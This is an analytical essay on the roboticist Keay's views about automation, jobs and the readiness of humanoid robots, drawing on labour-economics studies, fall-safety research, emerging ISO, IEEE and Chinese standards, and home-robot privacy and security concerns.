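Some growers buy robots for the reason she gives. In Souza's *Adding automation helps lower farm risk*, the operations chief of a Silicon Valley farm and processing company says that its labour supply "fluctuates like crazy". Robotic arms on its indoor processing line remove the tops, tails and peels of onions, which is easier than picking crops in a field. An early strawberry-picking robot in the Los Angeles Times' *As California’s labor shortage grows, farmers race to replace workers with robots* missed one berry in three. Sullivan conducted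 field visits, interviews and focus groups for *A Tale of Two Valleys* and found fully automated harvesting of romaine lettuce "highly unlikely" because of the skill and care it takes.

New machines keep arriving. Western Growers' *Beyond the Way We've Always Done It* (2026) introduces a start-up that is bringing harvesting robots to California. Its co-founder had found crews on his family's farm still doing by hand the work he did as a teenager. A shortage of pickers gives such a company eager customers, but it doesn't make it easier to build a robot that can pick strawberries.

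Labour shortages are partly due to low pay, and Riek and Irani reject the argument that such shortages make automation necessary. Better wages might bring some workers back to the harvest, but they would do less about farmers retiring with nobody to take over, which is the stronger part of Keay's case.

### What studies of industrial robots have found

An early comparison across countries is largely consistent with her view. Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, assembled data on 14 industries, and their Robohub summary, *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015), covers 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised productivity and wages and did not significantly change total hours worked, though they may have threatened low- and middle-skilled workers. In the version published in 2018, robots added about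 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth.

Results for the United States are worse. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by how heavily their industries were adopting robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar design for Germany from 1994 to 2014. They found job losses in manufacturing but none in total employment, because business services grew.

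In *Robots Create Jobs!*, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade group, points out that American carmakers installed more than 60,000 robots between 2010 and 2015 while the industry added 230,000 employees. But the industry was then recovering from a deep recession, so these figures do not show that the robots created the jobs.

All this evidence predates humanoids and today's AI, but it still doesn't support a general claim that robots leave employment unharmed. The effect varied by country, plausibly in part because people could move into other work more easily in some countries than in others.

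In *Will the robots come and take our jobs?* (Keay, 2015), Keay separated the issue of productivity and growth from that of "failing education and retraining", and asked who was responsible for the second. She added that companies have an interest in retaining workers. Skidelsky (2019), in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, reports a McKinsey study that links the two issues. McKinsey expected no net loss of jobs in the long run, but higher unemployment in the medium term if displaced workers were slow to find new jobs. Bad retraining therefore adds to the harm that productivity gains do in the medium term.

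Her remark about retention fits the evidence from Germany, where Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturers tended to keep their existing workers and give them different tasks. But it leaves out people the company has not yet hired, a serious omission now that the clearest sign of damage from AI is among people starting their careers.

### Human skills and household machines

By 2026, according to the hosts' account in the Foley report, Keay was arguing that human judgment, presence, taste and relationships would become more economically valuable. People still pay more for food cooked by a person, even though robot chefs were supposed to wipe out restaurant work.

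This is plausible for a restaurant where the cook is part of the attraction, but less so for a canteen or a burger chain, where most customers want a cheap meal quickly. A premium for human work also depends on customers with money to spend, and there can be fewer jobs even if they pay it. Judgment is a difficult case because people usually acquire it in junior positions. If companies stop hiring beginners, experienced staff may earn more while fewer people gain experience.

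She has come to expect home robots that look less like robots. She told Simpleweb that she expected a house to include at least one mobile robot within ten years, and hoped for a couple of robot arms. In the 2026 talk, she said the first household robot would more likely be the house itself, with intelligence built into furniture and fixtures.

She had already imagined such a house in a talk at Web Summit, a technology conference, which Robohub published as *How will robots and AI change our way of life in 2030?* (2017). The talk describes two versions of the same morning. In the comfortable version, the house wakes a parent with soft light and birdsong, and grows vegetables indoors. The family car takes the daughter to school with help from a remote operator. The parent works in a creative collective that uses algorithms to bid for jobs and provides better health cover than ordinary gig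 work.

The poor parent lives on Basic Income, a regular payment from the state. To see the day's calendar, the parent has to listen to five advertisements and submit five pieces of feedback, and does more of this to earn the right to veto some of the children's surveys. The parent works through a queue of small jobs, including driving passengers while answering customer-support calls, and gets health care in exchange for cells and DNA. At the mall, friendly robots follow shoppers with advertisements while other systems track their eyes and read their emotions.

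Neither parent is unemployed. The difference between them is who controls the machines and who supplies the data, so the talk is a better guide to Keay's worries than her notes on unemployment. She says the jobs most at risk are the ones that treat people most like machines, and concludes, "let's give the robots the gigs". Yet in her scenario the poor parent still has the gigs, and robots do the advertising. Cheaper machines alone would not give people the "living wage and a rewarding occupation" that she says they really want.

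### Who compensates the losers

Suppose robots make a region $10 million richer but cost its warehouse packers $3 million in wages. The winners could repay the packers in full and still be ahead, but nothing in the market requires them to. The packers will be worse off unless a government taxes some of the gain and spends it on income support, wage insurance or retraining.

The losses are also likely to fall on the places least able to absorb them. *How Robots Change the World*, a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, finds that robots cause almost twice as many manufacturing job losses in lower-skilled regions as in higher-skilled ones. Productivity gains also do not automatically raise wages. The Journalist's Resource cites a 2014 paper which found that American productivity had risen since the 1970s while real wages stagnated.

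Keay recognises the problem but proposes no policy for it in these essays, notes and talks. Her four recommendations of 2014 concern expertise and debate about robots, and none would pay or retrain displaced workers. In 2016 she shared, apparently without comment, the Guardian article *Automation may mean a post-work society but we shouldn’t be afraid* (Keay, 2016), which called for a universal basic income and much shorter working hours. A year later, the poor family whose morning she describes receives Basic Income but still has to do surveys and gigs. She asked in 2015 who was responsible for retraining, and her later talks don't answer the question.

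## Does she think humanoid robots are ready, safe and worthy of trust?

Keay thinks humanoid robots are worth building and trying out, but she does not expect billions of them or regard today's deployments as proof that they are ready. She has published less about safety in her own words. Her own comments on home humanoids are milder than the harshest criticism she quotes in her newsletters.

### Ten billion humanoids or 500,000

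Foley reports that in her 2026 talk Keay answered "no way" to forecasts of ten billion humanoids by 2040. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, had made such a forecast in 2024. Foley's report then gives a "realistic ceiling" of about 500,000 by 2035, which may be Keay's figure or her hosts'. The forecast is 20,000 times that ceiling. The five extra years explain little of the gap, because the number of humanoids would have to double about every four months to grow that much in that time.

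Keay has good reason to reject the figure of ten billion humanoids. That would be more than one for every person alive, and factories would have to build over 700 million a year from 2027 onwards. By comparison, carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year.

The 500,000 figure is harder to judge because the report does not specify whether it means robots sold in 2035 or all those sold by then. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters combined. Even if shipments stayed at that third-quarter rate, the total would pass 500,000 around the end of 2033, so the figure already looks too low as a cumulative ceiling. For annual sales to reach 500,000 in 2035, they would have to grow about 28 percent a year, which is quite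 plausible for a young industry.

Two other counts in the report need correcting. It says that Unitree, the Chinese market leader, shipped about 5,500 humanoids in 2025, a figure that "may quietly include quadrupeds". Unitree announced in January 2026 that it had shipped more than 5,500, counting only humanoids. The report also puts the world's industrial robots at two to three million, while the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million at work in 2024. The higher count still supports Keay's scepticism, since industrial robots took about sixty years to reach it.

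Dollar forecasts also vary widely. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) found "no believable market-sizing estimate" for humanoids, with published figures for 2032 ranging from $2 billion to $77 billion. The study attributes this to the difficulty of valuing a general-purpose machine. A company can calculate what a robot that paints car bodies is worth, but a humanoid may do several jobs of very different value.

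Keay has been more hopeful about American manufacturers. In *Humanoids are the front line of the US/China tech war* (2025), she saw "plenty of evidence" that US humanoid start-ups were more numerous than feared and more likely to be able to manufacture locally, even with a supply chain centred on China. So far, US companies have sold few humanoids compared with Chinese companies, which have 95 percent of the market according to a 2026 headline by the technology journalist John Koetsier.

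### Discovery instead of proof

The Foley report says that a pilot by the start-up Figure at a BMW plant mattered "even at 50% uptime", meaning availability for half of the planned working time. It also says that every humanoid deployment in the next five years should count as "discovery, not validation".

This pilot would have failed badly as validation, which would start with a target such as 95 percent uptime. But a pilot meant as discovery can still be useful if it shows which parts the robot drops, how often a person has to step in, and whether the job was worth automating. However, a company can describe any disappointing result as discovery. The report's own advice provides some protection. Founders should be able to say what they expect to learn from each step, and pilot customers should pay something, so that they have a reason to stop if they learn nothing useful.

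The industry has already discovered that hands are difficult. A chief scientist in the audience pointed out that nobody can light a match with anaesthetised fingers, however much text and video they have seen. Keay agreed that physical feedback was missing, and called companies making touch sensors and grippers the most exciting near-term development. Meanwhile, people are teaching humanoids by operating them. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

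### NEO and K-Scale

In the autumn of 2025, the company 1X opened advance orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. Where NEO could not manage a chore by itself, 1X planned to use teleoperation, in which a person at a distance controls the robot through its cameras and microphones. At about the same time K-Scale, which had been developing a cheap open-source humanoid, closed and refunded its advance orders. Keay discussed both in *1X, K-Scale, Gradient etc. Are humanoids ready for roll out?*

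Keay asked whether a premature launch would hurt the whole robotics industry or help it by attracting interest and investment. She did not answer directly, but added that inflated expectations generally lead to disappointment, a point she credited to Rodney Brooks by way of the roboticist Jeremy Fishel. Fishel judged NEO "too early for a product". He admired the engineering and thought some of the attacks on 1X were brutal, but argued that a human shape creates an expectation that the technology is nowhere near meeting. Keay's laws on good products and truthfulness address much the same concern.

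The warning about privacy came from Serena Ivaldi, another roboticist. She applauded 1X for reaching the point of entering homes, but called teleoperation over the internet "a huge privacy threat", especially where there are children. She worried about hackers and about AI companies that might misuse the recordings. Encryption can keep a hacker out of the video stream, but the remote operator has to see the kitchen to clean it, so protection from the operator would depend on measures such as blurred faces, rooms the robot may not enter, and a log the family can check.

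Keay praised NEO's waterproof hands, soft padding and washable cover, but asked whether they would be practical in regular use. In the LinkedIn reply she printed, Tori Master predicted a cover full of pet hair and kitchen grease, and compared NEO to early cars, whose owners also had to employ a mechanic.

K-Scale's closure also raises the question of whether buyers can trust a company to last as long as its robot. A home humanoid needs software updates, spare parts and perhaps remote operators. K-Scale's founder closed the company early enough to refund its customers. A family that already had the robot would have been worse off, though the company's open designs would have let somebody else repair it. Keay was curious to see what fans would do with those designs.

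### Why a legged robot cannot simply be switched off

An emergency stop doesn't necessarily make a humanoid robot safe. When the power goes off, a robot on two legs may fall on the person who pressed the button. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor stays where it is, because its brakes lock.

Prather and Keller explain this with the "support polygon", the area on the floor enclosed by a robot's points of contact. A machine can stand without effort while its centre of mass is above that area. A balancing robot relies on dynamic stability, which means it stays upright only through continuous powered control. When it walks, it must also keep moving its feet to reposition the polygon. Locking every joint does not solve the problem, because the locked pose may be unbalanced.

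The average humanoid in the study is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. A fall that drops its centre of mass by 70 centimetres releases about 450 joules, while the robot carries only about 8 joules when it walks into someone at half a metre per second. Limiting its speed therefore makes collisions much gentler but does very little to reduce the danger of falls, which could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

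Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the manufacturer has dealt with this. The third generation of its humanoid, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. The company later put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and gave it a controlled stop, which brings Digit to rest before the power goes off. Even so, Agility has kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers when its motion or stability could endanger employees.

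Agility designed its fifth-generation Digit to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes how it drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling is a sensible response, despite the comic headline, because it brings the robot's weight closer to the floor and gives it more contact with the ground.

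Proving that such a response works is harder than designing it. Safety engineers usually grade a protective function by its chance of failing dangerously in an hour of use. The main safety functions of industrial robots must reach a grade that allows less than one such failure in a million hours. A hundred robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would take two years to accumulate a million hours. This measure suits a relay that wears out but is a poor fit for balance, because a humanoid whose parts all work can still fall after stepping on a toy. The study therefore recommends also measuring how often a robot succeeds at particular actions, such as recovering from a push.

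A humanoid on a heavy wheeled base avoids most of this difficulty, but it cannot climb stairs. In the NEO newsletter, Keay treated whether the human form is best as an open question. She expects the first household robot to be the house itself. A kitchen cabinet with sensors and motors would avoid the difficulty altogether because it doesn't need to balance, though it could still record the family.

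### Standards for the factory and the home

The study came from a group of more than 60 people at IEEE, the engineers' professional body, who met for over a year, according to The Robot Report. Keay is listed as a contributor. The group found that existing safety standards for particular kinds of robot assume a fixed or statically stable base. It recommended a shared classification of robots, then tests of stability, then guidance on how humanoids should behave around people. Stability was the most urgent, because manufacturers currently have to show on their own that their balancing robots are safe enough.

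The main attempt to fill the gap is ISO 25785-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft.

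Humanoid robots may leave their safety cages before then. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected this to happen within 18 months and found the standards far from ready.

ISO 25785-1 will not cover homes. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A teleoperated humanoid in a family's home could therefore be outside its scope for both reasons.

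ISO 13482, a 2014 standard, covers household robots, and its stability requirements refer to wheelchair tests. ISO is revising it, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues there that this is a problem for robots that work closely with people. Another draft, BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), appeared in January.

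China has moved faster and set numerical requirements. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth specifies a simulated test course on which buyers can compare different companies' robots. A humanoid must be able to walk steadily at one metre per second on flat ground, and its sensors must update their readings of its own body at least 200 times a second. The recommended top speed near people is half a metre per second.

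A robot must also succeed in at least 90 percent of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85 percent for objects that bend or break easily. E Lei, who helped draft the part on movement, says these figures are minimums. They would let a factory compare two robots, but a household would not be happy with a robot that failed to grasp one plate in ten. iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports on an international performance standard that tests walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that performs well on stairs is less likely to fall, but the standard does not measure what would happen to a person below if it did.

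### Distance, hacking and enforcement

Keay wrote about safety again in autumn 2026. In a September newsletter, she asked "How close to that robot are you willing to get?" and promised an open-source project that might save a reader's life, "or a few fingers". In the headline of an October issue, she suggested that cybersecurity "may be a missing piece for functional safety", but gave enforcement greater weight. These headlines show which issues she thought worth raising, but not how she would set a safe distance or who she thinks should handle enforcement.

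Distance matters partly because of the emergency stop. As Prather and Keller note, a button on the robot's body is always near the robot. But a person has to approach a malfunctioning robot to press it. A remote control avoids this only if the person who needs it is holding it.

Cybersecurity and functional safety are also linked. Failure-rate calculations mostly cover parts that fail by chance, but an attacker can choose the worst moment or disable the safety function first. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including humanoids. It let someone nearby take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. The head of OpenMind, a company that sells robot software, warned in Fortune (2025) that a hacker anywhere in the world could use a household robot to open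 the front door from inside.

Researchers have paid less attention to such attacks than to collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

People's trust in a robot may have little to do with this evidence. Prather and Keller's group surveyed people about humanoids and found that respondents assumed they could sense, reason and communicate much as a human does. Someone who believes this may step in front of a robot and expect it to notice. A robot can also alarm people while behaving safely, by swinging an arm quickly or standing too close. When a humanoid walked down Fifth Avenue in December 2026, it "turned heads and raised eyebrows", according to AFP's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*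 (2026). Winning over the crowd would help sales, but a friendly walk does nothing to reduce the danger of people trusting robots too much.

### From factory tests to homes

If a humanoid picked and packed car parts on a working production line with 96 percent success, that would be good evidence that it could do useful factory work, but it would not settle whether the robot was ready for a home. Such a record would also be harder to dismiss than a polished demonstration, which, as Koetsier points out, shows only what a robot can do under ideal conditions.

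Robots face different demands in a home. If a chore takes twenty steps, each with a 96 percent chance of success, a robot that cannot recover from mistakes would finish it only 44 percent of the time. At the 90 percent in China's standard, it would finish 12 percent of the time. A robot that notices a dropped spoon and picks it up would do much better, so recovery may matter more in a kitchen than a few extra points of accuracy. A success rate also leaves out how the robot failed, since dropping a car part and falling on a colleague would each count as one failure.

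Simulated tests, such as the one in China's standards, leave out more. A simulation cannot injure anyone, and it simplifies the friction, soft materials and sense of touch that make real hands difficult to use. Even an AI model that succeeded in every simulated attempt would still need testing on a real robot.

Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies data for training AI, told Koetsier that homes combine children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. He thinks humanoid companies are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems that learn from every unexpected failure. iMerit sells services for that purpose, but his point about rare events is still valid.

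Even a trial with no injuries has to be very large to be reassuring. If a robot made 3,000 visits to kitchens without hurting anyone, the usual statistical test would show only that it injures someone on fewer than about one visit in 1,000. At that rate, robots visiting 10,000 homes once a day could still injure up to about ten people a day.
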